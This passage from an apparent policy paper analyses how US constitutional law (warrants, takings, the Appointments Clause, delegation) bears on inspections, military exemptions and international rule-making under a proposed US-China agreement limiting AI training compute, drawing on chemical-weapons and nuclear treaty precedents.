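Condition 18 bars anyone from sending a sample taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The rule protects trade secrets, since a chemical sample can reveal more about a process than an inspector needs to know. But it also forces a suspicious foreign government to rely on an analysis done in the United States, and it gives other countries a reason to keep their own samples at home. The MIRI draft similarly forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. Such rules reduce confidence in the results, but an AI agreement could limit this effect by letting inspectors bring their own sealed computer, run their tests on it and leave it behind.

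Condition 16 penalizes the OPCW for leaks. If an OPCW employee deliberately discloses an American company's confidential information and the company suffers a loss as a result, the president must notify Congress within 30 days. The OPCW's Director-General then has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity from legal action. Otherwise, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution until the immunity is waived or the president certifies that the company is satisfied. Another condition initially capped the contribution at $25 million a year, which limited the penalty to $12.5 million. A stolen training method could be worth far more to a competitor. An AI agreement would need a larger penalty or, better, a fund that compensates the company directly.

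### When the owner refuses

Three Supreme Court decisions show what the Constitution requires when a business refuses an inspection. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), Bill Barlow, who owned a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho, turned away a federal workplace safety inspector. The Court held that the agency needed a warrant but did not need evidence that Barlow had broken the law. A judge could issue an administrative warrant if the agency had chosen the firm under a neutral plan. A published schedule for visiting every declared data center would easily meet that standard.

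Closely regulated industries get less protection from warrantless searches. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard. Junkyards were closely regulated, and their owners knew from state law to expect inspections. The law also limited when the police could come and what they could examine. City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and the Court struck the rule down because hotel owners had no chance to seek a neutral review before facing punishment for refusing. The majority said the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

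Data centers would probably not become the fifth such industry, at least until Congress had regulated them as a dangerous business for some years. An AI agreement doesn't need them to, because the government can usually get an administrative warrant quickly. It would seldom need one, since most companies would rather consent than quarrel with the agency that licenses them.

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told a Senate subcommittee before the vote that the closely regulated exception was "pernicious to the core". He thought a search needs particular facts and an independent judge, and that a regulator's schedule cannot replace either. He also drew on John Yoo's analysis, which divided the Burger test into five factors, to argue that the convention failed three of them. He quoted Barry Kellman, a defender of the convention, who expected courts to tolerate intrusive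 inspections more readily if they did not lead to criminal charges. Pilon answered that an intrusive search without a warrant violates a person's rights whatever happens afterwards.

Warrants answer that objection, but Pilon thought that if the United States insisted on them, other countries could insist on equivalent protections, and inspections abroad would then reveal little. He concluded that the convention could be constitutional or useful, but not both. The later record suggests otherwise for routine visits, since American officials hosted a hundred of them under the Senate's warrant rule. His argument is stronger for challenge inspections.

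### Probable cause and the hidden data center

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, examined the first bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bill would have required judges to issue a warrant once officials showed that the treaty was in force, that it covered the site and that they had followed its procedures. It would also have barred courts from stopping an inspection. Hersey and Ventura argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, because the accusation behind a challenge inspection would rarely contain enough evidence for probable cause. Yet if a judge refused the warrant or took too long to issue it, the United States could break its promise to open the site. Congress later adopted the Senate's criminal standard, so officials must now show probable cause to get a warrant.

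Delaying inspections helps cheaters in every country. During the Senate debate, Jon Kyl of Arizona, an opponent of the convention, quoted a 1993 intelligence estimate that a determined government could use the permitted delays and managed access to hide a small chemical weapons program from challenge inspectors (Congressional Record, 1997). A nerve agent laboratory can fit in an ordinary building and use common equipment.

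Large data centers are much harder to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. That many H100s and their supporting equipment draw more than ten megawatts, and the servers that hold them weigh about 160 tons. But a satellite image or an electricity bill can show only that a data center exists, not that someone is training a forbidden model there.

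The register of chips would largely solve this problem. If Congress made it a crime to run an unregistered cluster above the size limit, an investigator would not have to prove what the chips were being used for. Sales records, power use and the site's absence from the register could together establish probable cause. Officials would already be monitoring registered clusters, so they would seldom need a challenge inspection to learn how the owners were using them.

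Small clusters are harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips, and a few dozen H100s can fit in a back room. The best evidence of a small cluster would be a sworn statement from an employee who had seen the machines. Judges routinely issue warrants on that kind of evidence, so protecting whistleblowers would help these inspections more than a broader right of entry would.

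A tip from China would also need support. In Illinois v. Gates (1983), the Supreme Court let the police rely on an anonymous letter about drug dealing because they had confirmed parts of it themselves. American officials would have to check a Chinese accusation in the same way, perhaps against utility records. China might not want to reveal how it learned of a suspected site, and the United States would have the same worry about its own sources in China. A probable-cause rule would therefore block some justified inspections as well as speculative ones.

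The MIRI draft leaves little time for any of this, since the host must open the site within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so one day may be enough if the evidence is ready. Until the site opens, foreign officials could watch it and search any person or vehicle leaving. This search power is riskier than the inspection. Soviet inspectors at Magna measured large cargo, but under the draft a Chinese official could search an American engineer's bag without a warrant. American officers should do those searches, under American rules, while the foreign team watches.

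The agreement could reduce the danger of a deadlock by borrowing a clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a host to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on searches and property. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. Under such a clause, a judge's refusal to authorize a search would not automatically put the United States in breach. But a government without independent courts could invent a constitutional obstacle to avoid an inspection.

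Congress could also lower the warrant standard for challenge inspections. Barlow's allows an administrative warrant on specific evidence of a violation, even if the evidence would not satisfy a criminal court. Hersey and Ventura argue that such warrants do not suit challenge inspections. The warrants would be easier to defend if Congress barred prosecutors from using what the inspectors found, because the purpose of the search would then be to check compliance rather than to convict anyone. The government would give up some convictions, but other countries care more about stopping a forbidden training run than about sending an American to prison. The Senate would have to accept less protection than it demanded in 1997.

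### Access as a taking of property

Even with a warrant, the government might have to pay for the access. California used to let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this rule took the growers' property, so the state owed them compensation. The Court reasoned that owning land includes the right to keep strangers out, so the government takes something even if the strangers come only part of the time.

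Resident inspectors would be in a data center far more often than the union organizers were on the farm, but Chief Justice John Roberts allowed two exceptions that help the case for inspections. A search that complies with the Fourth Amendment is generally not a taking. The government may also require access as a condition of a license or permit if the access is closely related and proportionate to the risk the permit addresses. Roberts expected most health and safety inspections to pass this test.

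A company could reply that running computers in its own building is an ordinary use of property, not a benefit granted by the government. The Court accepted a similar argument in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), when it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), it had treated permission to sell pesticides as one. For courts to see large AI clusters as more like pesticides than raisins, Congress would need to explain in the statute why the clusters are dangerous. It should also exempt clusters that could not do what the agreement forbids. Constant supervision of hazardous businesses is not new. As Scher and colleagues point out, federal inspectors already work permanently at commercial nuclear plants, and slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors on site.

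Cameras and sealed monitoring devices raise a similar issue. In Loretto v. Teleprompter (1982), the Court held that even a small cable television box on an apartment building was a taking. New York generally treated one dollar as fair payment for such equipment. Compensation for a camera and a desk would be similarly small, though compensation for a leaked trade secret could be very large. The law implementing the chemical convention already lets companies sue the United States for property losses caused by international inspectors, and an AI statute could copy it. Because the remedy is money, Cedar Point makes inspections more expensive but doesn't prevent them, so other countries would lose no assurance.

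### Inspectors without an American appointment

John Yoo raised a more fundamental objection in a 1998 article on the chemical convention. He relied on the Appointments Clause, which says who may choose the officers of the United States. The Supreme Court held in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be appointed in a way the clause allows. Yoo argued that OPCW inspectors exercise federal power when they search an American plant, although no American official appointed them and voters cannot hold anyone responsible for the inspectors' actions. Pilon thought this the strongest objection to the convention. He added that the people had never given Congress a power that it could pass on to foreign officials.

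The objection depends on what the inspector may do. An OPCW inspector who asks to see a storage tank has little power. The inspector can look at the tank and report to an international body, but American officials get the warrant and lead the visit, and American law punishes an owner who unlawfully blocks it. Yoo himself suggested that Congress could solve the problem by requiring a warrant from a federal judge before each search. No court has struck down a CWC inspection on this ground, but owners have refused so few inspections that courts have had little occasion to consider the question.

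The MIRI draft's rule that mid-sized training runs need both an American and a Chinese signature is much more vulnerable to an Appointments Clause challenge. Either inspector may refuse to sign or demand changes. If Congress made it a crime to start without both signatures, a Chinese official could make a run in Virginia illegal by declining to sign. That is significant authority under almost any reading of Buckley, and the president would neither have appointed the official nor be able to remove them. The company's consent would probably not solve this problem, since the clause protects the public as well as the company.

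This fault is easy to fix. An American official alone should issue the permit under American law. The Chinese inspector would see the same evidence and visit the site, and could file a written objection within a fixed time. The American official would have to answer the objection but could overrule it. China could then take the dispute to the agreement's council or, as a last resort, withdraw from the agreement. The same rule would apply to an American inspector in Hangzhou.

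China and the United States would each lose their veto over the other's training runs. Each would still know about a disputed run before it began, which matters more for security than the inspector's signature does. A ten-day wait after an objection would give the governments time to talk and would add little to the months a developer spends planning a large project. Congress should let the American official shorten the wait in an emergency, so that the foreign inspector never has the final say.

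### Ways to arrange the visit

The safest arrangement under American law is for American officials to conduct the search while foreign inspectors observe. The MIRI draft already uses a form of this when countries first gather their chips, by letting foreign inspectors accompany domestic authorities. In Wilson v. Layne (1999), the Supreme Court held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by bringing journalists into a home, because the journalists did nothing to help carry out the warrant. The warrant should therefore name the foreign observers and explain why the search needs them, such as their ability to identify a disguised training run.

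Under this arrangement, a host may show observers only what it wants them to see. To limit this, the foreign inspectors should choose which racks and records to examine, and an American should open them. Any refusal should go into the report. Chinese officials would lead the visits in China, so American observers would need the same right to choose there. They would still learn less than if they could open the racks and records themselves.

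**Consent through a permit** would cover most of the remaining inspections. Gun dealers accept inspections when they take a federal license, and the Supreme Court relied partly on that choice when it upheld a warrantless search in United States v. Biswell (1972). The operator of a large cluster could accept scheduled visits and resident monitors on the same basis. If it later refused a visit, it would lose the permit and have to switch off its AI chips until the visit took place. Other countries could tolerate a long court case if the chips were off throughout. Inspecting a hidden cluster would still require a warrant, because an operator who never applied for a permit hasn't consented to inspection.

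Monitors who stay at the perimeter, as at Magna, intrude least. They could read power meters and check chip deliveries without seeing any code. They might suit a site that runs existing models over network connections too slow for large-scale training. They would be a poor choice for a site that could train a new model, because the activity that matters there happens inside. Monitors at the gate can also only report a violation, not prevent it, as the railcars at Votkinsk showed.

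Using inspectors from countries that both sides accept would ease the fear of espionage. The MIRI draft already requires both the accused country and its accuser to approve the members of a challenge inspection team. Extending this rule to routine visits might put a Swiss or Singaporean engineer in the Virginia data center instead of a Chinese one. Yoo's objection would remain, because a Swiss inspector would not be an American officer either. Beijing would also have to trust another country's engineer, and few countries outside the AI industry's main centers have many people who could recognize a disguised training run.

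For declared data centers, a drafter could have American officials lead the visits, require operators to consent to them as a condition of a permit, and let foreign observers choose what to examine. At suspected hidden sites, American officers could guard the exits, with foreign observers beside them, while a judge considers the warrant. This would still leave a serious gap, because American officials might lack the evidence to enter a building where a few dozen chips were running in a back room and nobody inside had come forward. Other countries would have to accept that risk.

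## Exempting military and classified sites from inspection

Foreign observers can inspect a commercial data center under warrants and escorts, but no president is likely to let Chinese officials walk through a building where an intelligence agency runs its models. A drafter can exempt such a building through a national security exclusion, or keep it open to inspection but let the host hide the sensitive parts, an arrangement called managed access. Other countries learn nothing about an excluded site, while under managed access they learn something and the host must usually give them other evidence about whatever it has hidden.

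The United States has a national security exclusion in its agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The exclusion satisfied the Pentagon and caused little offense abroad, but copying it into an AI agreement would do far more damage.

### The exclusion in the nuclear protocol

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear work. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have no such duty. Some industrial countries feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets while American competitors were exempt. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance".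 This voluntary offer was critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). It became a formal agreement in 1977, which took effect in 1980.

Under its offer to accept IAEA inspections, the United States listed about 245 eligible sites, none of them under the Defense Department. The agency had inspected only 19 by 2004. From 1993, it inspected sites only when the United States asked it to check nuclear material that the weapons program no longer needed.

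After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium near a building its inspectors regularly visited. It responded with the Model Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more and inspectors can visit some undeclared places. Norman Wulf, who led the American negotiators, recalled that Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain resisted strong provisions and argued that Washington could not credibly demand rules it would not accept. President Bill Clinton then promised to accept every provision, subject to a national security exclusion. Wulf credited this promise with breaking the deadlock, and the United States signed its own protocol in June 1998.

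The American Additional Protocol adds two rights to the model text. Article 1.b lets the United States refuse to apply the protocol wherever it "decides" that doing so would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. Article 1.c lets it use managed access to protect the same things. Article 7 gives every country with an Additional Protocol a weaker form of managed access, which covers trade secrets, safety and information that could help someone build a bomb.

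Nobody outside the American government reviews a decision to use the national security exclusion. Linton Brooks, who ran the nuclear weapons agency, told the committee that the United States could invoke it "unilaterally and without explanation". Inside the government, the department whose secrets are involved decides alone. The Defense Department planned to exclude all of its own facilities. Its purchasing rule, *National security exclusion*, also covers contractors. When a company must report an activity under the protocol, the department's program manager first makes a security assessment. Brooks promised that officials would not treat the exclusion as a "national-inconvenience exemption", but the article contains no test that would stop them from doing so.

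The United States declares only activities that it is prepared to let the IAEA verify, so the exclusion takes effect before any inspector arrives, and the agency gets no list of what was left out. In April 2002 the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, wrote to the head of the IAEA that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of its rights and did not have to justify this to anyone.

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the protocol 19 to 0 in March 2004, with two conditions and eight understandings, and the full Senate consented that month. The president had to certify that, within 180 days of ratification, rules on the exclusion and managed access would be in force and officials would have assessed how vulnerable the sensitive sites were. One understanding required the government to follow Brill's letter. Another covered changes to the list of declared sites, giving Congress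 60 days to block an addition on security grounds but only a notice and an explanation when the president removes a site for security reasons. An AI statute should instead make it easier to open a site to inspection than to close one.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the government to spend $20 million to $30 million at the start and $10 million to $15 million a year afterwards, mostly to protect military and commercial secrets. The additional IAEA inspections themselves would cost about $240,000 a year.

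Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006. Its findings, now in the U.S. Code, describe American participation as "completely voluntary". The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* bars the government from declaring any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening it to the IAEA. Brooks had described excluding sites as a right that officials could choose whether to use, but Congress required them to exclude these sites. The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after it was signed, and in March its text became an addendum to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*.

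### Why other countries accepted the exclusion

The IAEA never answered Brill's letter, and the committee's staff found no sign of a bad reaction when they asked about it in Vienna. The exclusion did not keep other countries from joining either. Additional Protocols were in force in 39 countries in March 2004, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) later counted 129. Brooks believed the American example had helped, though he admitted "one can never prove these things".

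The other nuclear powers agreed to less than the United States did. Brooks testified that Russia and China had accepted much more limited protocols, and he recalled that China's included a security exemption. Wulf thought that no other country had both American provisions, although Russia had a type of exclusion. Britain accepted only a limited version of the article on environmental sampling, which lets inspectors look for traces of nuclear work across a wide area. The American example may have persuaded countries without nuclear weapons, but America's rivals did not open up as far.

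The exclusion was tolerable because the protocol is meant to help inspectors find secret nuclear work in countries that have promised not to build weapons. The United States had made no such promise, and everyone knew it had undeclared weapons sites. As the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations observed, the IAEA had little to discover there. Germany and Japan wanted American companies to carry the same burdens as their own, and on the civilian side those companies did.

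Under an AI agreement, the United States would itself promise not to train models above the limit, and it could secretly break that promise at a data center excluded from inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match for such an agreement, because in joining it the United States gave up the weapons that the inspectors look for.

### The president's power to refuse

The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty itself has no such exclusion. The provision begins "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but it sets no deadline and requires no alternative to the inspection.

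The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets stricter rules for short-notice inspections. The host must provide access within the area that the accusing state has marked out. It may manage that access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. A president who refused access would probably be violating the convention, even though the refusal would be lawful under US law.

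The refusal power is also hard to reconcile with the U.S. Senate's demands in 1997. The Senate expected strict compliance from every party, measured by performance rather than effort. If another country's violation threatened American security, the president was to urgently seek a challenge inspection there. Yet Congress reserved the right to refuse such inspections in the United States. Any other party could pass the same law and cite the American one as its model. No government has tested the power by requesting a challenge inspection at an American site, although Cuba has accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantanamo Bay.

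### Managed access in a shared data center

Commercial and secret computing often depend on the same companies. In December 2022, the Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, covering work from unclassified to top secret. If one hall of a data center served an intelligence agency, an exclusion written like Article 1.b could exempt the whole campus from inspection. Declared and secret work would then take place side by side, as happened in Iraq.

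Article 1.c of the nuclear protocol allows inspectors to see civilian work at an installation that also does secret work, if managed access can protect the secrets. Such sites were not rare, since the Defense Department expected to have interests at some of the 500 or more laboratories, universities and factories that the United States might declare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways for a host country to protect secrets during an inspection. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present, which keeps the rest of the sample's composition private. Data center inspections could use a similar test that reports only whether a computation was a training run above the limit, without revealing the model or the customer.

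Random selective access lets inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms, and the host doesn't know beforehand which they will pick. If a forbidden training run occupies 20 of a data center's 100 server rooms, inspectors who choose ten rooms at random have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If the run occupies only two rooms, the chance falls to about 19 percent, so the method works well against large violations but badly against small ones.

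Inspectors may find nothing even in a well-chosen room if the operator has stopped the run. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host 108 hours to open a site, which would be far too slow for AI because a program can vanish in seconds, while chemical residue can stay in a pipe. The inspection itself may last only 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Inspectors would also need records that the operator could not alter, to check what the chips had been doing before the visit.

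### How much computing an exemption can hide

The danger of an excluded site depends on how many chips it holds. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs waste some of this capacity, so assume 40 percent utilization. Ten thousand exempt H100s would then perform:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

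At that rate they would reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 70 hours, before a host following the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable had to admit inspectors. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips could match in 12 days.

| Exempt H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
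|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 290 days | About 80 years |
| 1,000 | About 29 days | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | About 290 days |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours | About 29 days |

One H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year at this utilization. About 80 of them could therefore complete a banned run within a year if the limit were 10^24 FLOP, and about 8,000 could if it were 10^26. If governments could exempt many more chips than that, the limit would bind only companies.

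An American senator who wants a generous exemption for the Pentagon has to accept an equally generous one for the People's Liberation Army. If the agreement copied Article 1.b, China alone would decide which of its data centers to exclude, and it would not have to list them or explain why. American satellites might detect a large site but could not show what it was computing. The Chinese military could train a model there and copy it to ordinary data centers across the country.

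### Ways to limit the exemption

The most direct remedy is a ceiling on exempt chips. It should cover all of a country's exempt sites together, because several small clusters can each train a model or, with fast enough connections, share one training run. Foreign inspectors could not count chips inside an exempt site, so they would have to count them on the way in. Each government would report every transfer from the civilian register to its exempt stock, and the others could compare the totals with chipmakers' sales. Chips bought secretly before the agreement would escape the count. The United States would also have to disclose how much secret computing power it has, but not how that power is used.

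Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling on chips at exempt sites would be around 80 H100s, too few to be much use to a modern military. No ceiling would both meet the Pentagon's needs and protect that limit. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling of a few thousand chips becomes plausible.

If a company moved its classified work out of its commercial halls and into a separate building, the exemption would cover only that building, and inspectors could see everything on the commercial side. The government would pay for the duplicate power and cooling, and it would reveal to foreign intelligence services where some of its secret computing takes place. It could limit both the expense and the exposure by using separate buildings for large clusters and managed access for small ones.

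Monitoring from outside would help enforce the ceiling. A meter on the incoming power line would expose a site that held 10,000 H100s but claimed only 1,000. Detailed readings might also reveal when the military was unusually busy, perhaps before an operation, but monthly totals would reduce that risk. A power meter alone cannot reliably distinguish training a model from using it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining power sensors with partial reruns of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. It also proposes devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Both methods still face unsolved technical problems, and the second would put foreign-approved equipment inside the excluded building. Outside monitors could at least check that the building's network links were too slow for its chips to join a training run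 elsewhere.

Inspectors with security clearances could go further inside, but the United States and China would not trust the same people. The United States would trust an American with a clearance, but China would trust neither that inspector nor a cleared British one. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars citizens of both the accused country and its accuser from a challenge inspection team. The United States can already keep out inspectors it distrusts, and under the U.S. Code provisions that implement the convention, courts cannot review the president's objection to an individual inspector. Vetting of this kind lowers the risk of espionage in a shared commercial data center, but it will not persuade either military to admit the other's choice of inspector to its most secret rooms.

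The last remedy is the chemical convention's duty to show compliance by other means. A host might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look in from the doorway. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects something similar of American nuclear companies, which may conceal what the government considers sensitive but must make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way. A military data center could, for example, offer sealed usage records or rerun a randomly chosen hour of work on a trusted computer.

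The agreement should replace the unconditional power to refuse inspections with a conditional one. The president could still turn inspectors away, but would have to make the decision personally, notify the other parties and offer substitute evidence within a few days. Congress should also receive notice of every refusal. If the evidence did not resolve the other parties' concerns, they could treat the refusal as grounds for suspending their own obligations. These conditions would limit the Pentagon's freedom to keep inspectors out, but the United States could hold China to the same terms.

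An AI agreement should let governments keep the work at a military site secret, but not the site's existence. Each government would declare its military data centers, count their chips toward a ceiling, accept meters outside the buildings, and answer suspicions with evidence that substitutes for an inspection. It would not have to reveal its models, data or missions. This is less protection than Article 1.b of the US Additional Protocol gives American nuclear sites, and the Pentagon would probably resist it. If the training limit were as low as 10^24 FLOP, these measures would not be enough, because a government could use any useful number of exempt chips to exceed it within weeks. Negotiators would have to raise the limit or, as the MIRI draft does, put automated checks inside the military's own data centers.

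## Licensing and rule changes by an international body

Senators can read a fixed limit on training runs, such as 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, before they vote on it. The MIRI draft also lets an international body make new decisions after the vote. Granting a company a permit, ordering it to stop, and changing the rules for everyone raise different legal problems, and a drafter can keep one of these powers and drop the others. Critics call such powers supranational and tend to attack them together.

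### Permits, stop orders and new rules

The draft's permit system requires American and Chinese signatures, and it also lets the technical body refuse a mid-sized training run if the body's staff do not get enough access to the code and data. The body decides how much access is enough. It also keeps a list of approved training techniques, and no run above 10^22 FLOP may use any others, so a company with a new method would need approval for the method as well as the run. Even moving AI chips from one American site to another would require 14 days' notice and the body's consent.

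The power to stop work is broader. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause one training run, or a whole class of them, until it considers them safe. Scher and colleagues do not define "worrisome" or limit how long a pause may last. Governments can use their dispute procedure, but companies cannot. The United States could veto a pause, which would remain in force until then.

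Rule changes affect people who have never dealt with the body. The Director-General could use the thirty-day emergency power to lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring. Scher and colleagues think the threshold might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. A laboratory with ten H100s, which the rules had not covered, could then be in breach of them within a day.

Permits and stop orders apply a rule to a particular company. This is executive work, so they mainly raise the Appointments Clause problem that John Yoo identified in chemical inspections. A new threshold applies to everyone, as a statute does, so it raises the objection to delegation.

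### The objection to delegation

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may leave decisions to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test from J. W. Hampton v. United States (1928). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president raise or lower tariffs by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad. The Court has struck down delegations to the executive branch in only two cases, both in 1935.

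Those cases concerned American officials. The president appoints the head of an American agency, Congress controls its budget, and courts can review its rules. None of this would be true of the Director-General. A large enough change to the agreement would also need the Senate's consent, because it would amount to a new treaty.

Curtis Bradley, one of the scholars in Spiro's group, argued in a 2003 article that transfers of power to international institutions weaken political accountability. He proposed that courts presume their decisions have no domestic force until American institutions act on them. In a 2004 reply to critics of international delegation, Edward Swaine argued that it can serve constitutional values by dispersing power that might otherwise collect in Washington. Defenders also point out that the United States consents when it joins an international institution, and can leave.

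Swaine's argument is reasonable for a body that settles trade disputes among many countries. It is weaker when applied to an official who could make an American's work illegal overnight, because that American cannot vote the official out. Bradley's proposal would answer that complaint without keeping the United States out of the AI body.

In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court showed how much power Congress can still delegate within the United States. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough to cover these subsidies, but set no rate. A private nonprofit company estimates the fund's needs every quarter, and its figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three. Justice Elena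 Kagan wrote that the statute gave the FCC adequate guidance and that the company only advised it.

Congress could therefore let an American agency adjust AI thresholds for a stated purpose, and an international body could do the calculations. The ruling does not support relying on a foreign body that American officials cannot overrule. Three justices thought even the telephone fund went too far, so a careful Congress would also write numerical bounds into an AI statute.

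### A pesticide and the ozone treaty

The closest case on international rule changes is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in 2006. It concerned the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1997, the parties agreed that by 2005 developed countries would stop making and using methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil. They allowed exceptions for "critical uses", which they would decide on at later meetings.

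The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then met again in March 2004 and allowed 8,942 tons, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. In their decisions, the parties also told countries to take account of available stocks and keep critical uses to a minimum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorized the full amounts and let other users draw on the stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole critical-use allowance.

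The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that Congress had told the EPA to follow the protocol and that the parties' decisions therefore bound the agency. The judges accepted that the EPA's rule would probably give two to four of the group's members skin cancer, which gave it standing to sue. But they held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

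Judge Raymond Randolph reasoned that treating the decisions as law would mean either that Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body or that the parties could amend a treaty without the president and the Senate. The court avoided that constitutional question by reading the protocol as an "agreement to agree" that created political commitments. Randolph wrote that if the United States made a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and diplomats later agreed on a highway speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. The other parties also had not treated the EPA's rule as a violation.

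The ruling is narrower than opponents of international bodies might like, because the D.C. Circuit interpreted a statute and did not hold that delegation is unconstitutional. Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the court had not decided whether an international tribunal's judgments bind the United States at home. The Supreme Court took up that question two years later in Medellín.

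If Congress had enacted only the original number, a court would probably treat the Director-General's new threshold the same way. If Congress instead banned training above the limit "as changed by the Director-General", a judge could no longer avoid the constitutional question, and the government might lose. It would be safer for the statute to leave the change to an American agency. But until the agency acted, an American company could lawfully keep training up to the old limit, while Beijing might already have stopped its own companies.

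### How other treaties update their rules

The Montreal Protocol separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers. It binds all parties about six months after they receive formal notice, without fresh ratification. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The parties agreed to add the refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, and the U.S. Senate did not consent until 2022.

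Congress has handled adjustments to the Montreal Protocol in two ways. Its 1990 definition of the protocol includes any adjustments the parties adopt. For methyl bromide, Congress later told the EPA to follow the protocol's phaseout schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and to be no stricter. The first approach incorporates changes faster, but the second leaves no doubt that Congress made the rule.

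Aviation rules give countries more freedom. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a new standard takes effect unless a majority of countries disapprove. A country that does not bring its own rules into line with a changed standard must notify the organization within 60 days, which is called filing a difference. This procedure protects the country's right to refuse, but other countries may then decline to recognize its aircraft or pilot certificates. Over the high seas, the international rules of the air apply without exceptions.

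Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of controlled chemicals takes effect if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the parties, so one country cannot block it alone. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Novichok family of nerve agents in October 2018, after an attack in England involving one of them. The change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall about sixfold in 20 months.

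When the U.S. Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it treated amendments differently from additions to the treaty's chemical lists. Condition 6 requires an American representative to vote on every proposed amendment, and the president to submit any adopted amendment to the Senate as a treaty. For additions to the lists, Condition 23 gives the Senate notice and consultation but no veto. The president must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days of a proposal. The president must then report on its effects on industry, national security and inspections within 60 days of the proposal or 30 days of the Executive Council's recommendation, whichever comes first. The president must also consult the Senate about whether to object before the Council acts.

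That division would suit an AI agreement, although it would rule out amendment by council agreement alone, which the MIRI draft uses. Changes to the agreement's purposes, its governing body or the kinds of activity it restricts should go back to the Senate, but changes to numbers within limits the Senate has already approved should require only consultation. Condition 23's deadlines are too long for such changes, since a thirty-day emergency change could lapse before the president's report arrived. An AI version could require notice within a day, a report within a week and consultation before the United States agrees to any extension.

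### Certifying countries instead of companies

An international body could certify countries instead of licensing companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body, an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and check whether each government's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would license the companies, and national courts would punish violations.

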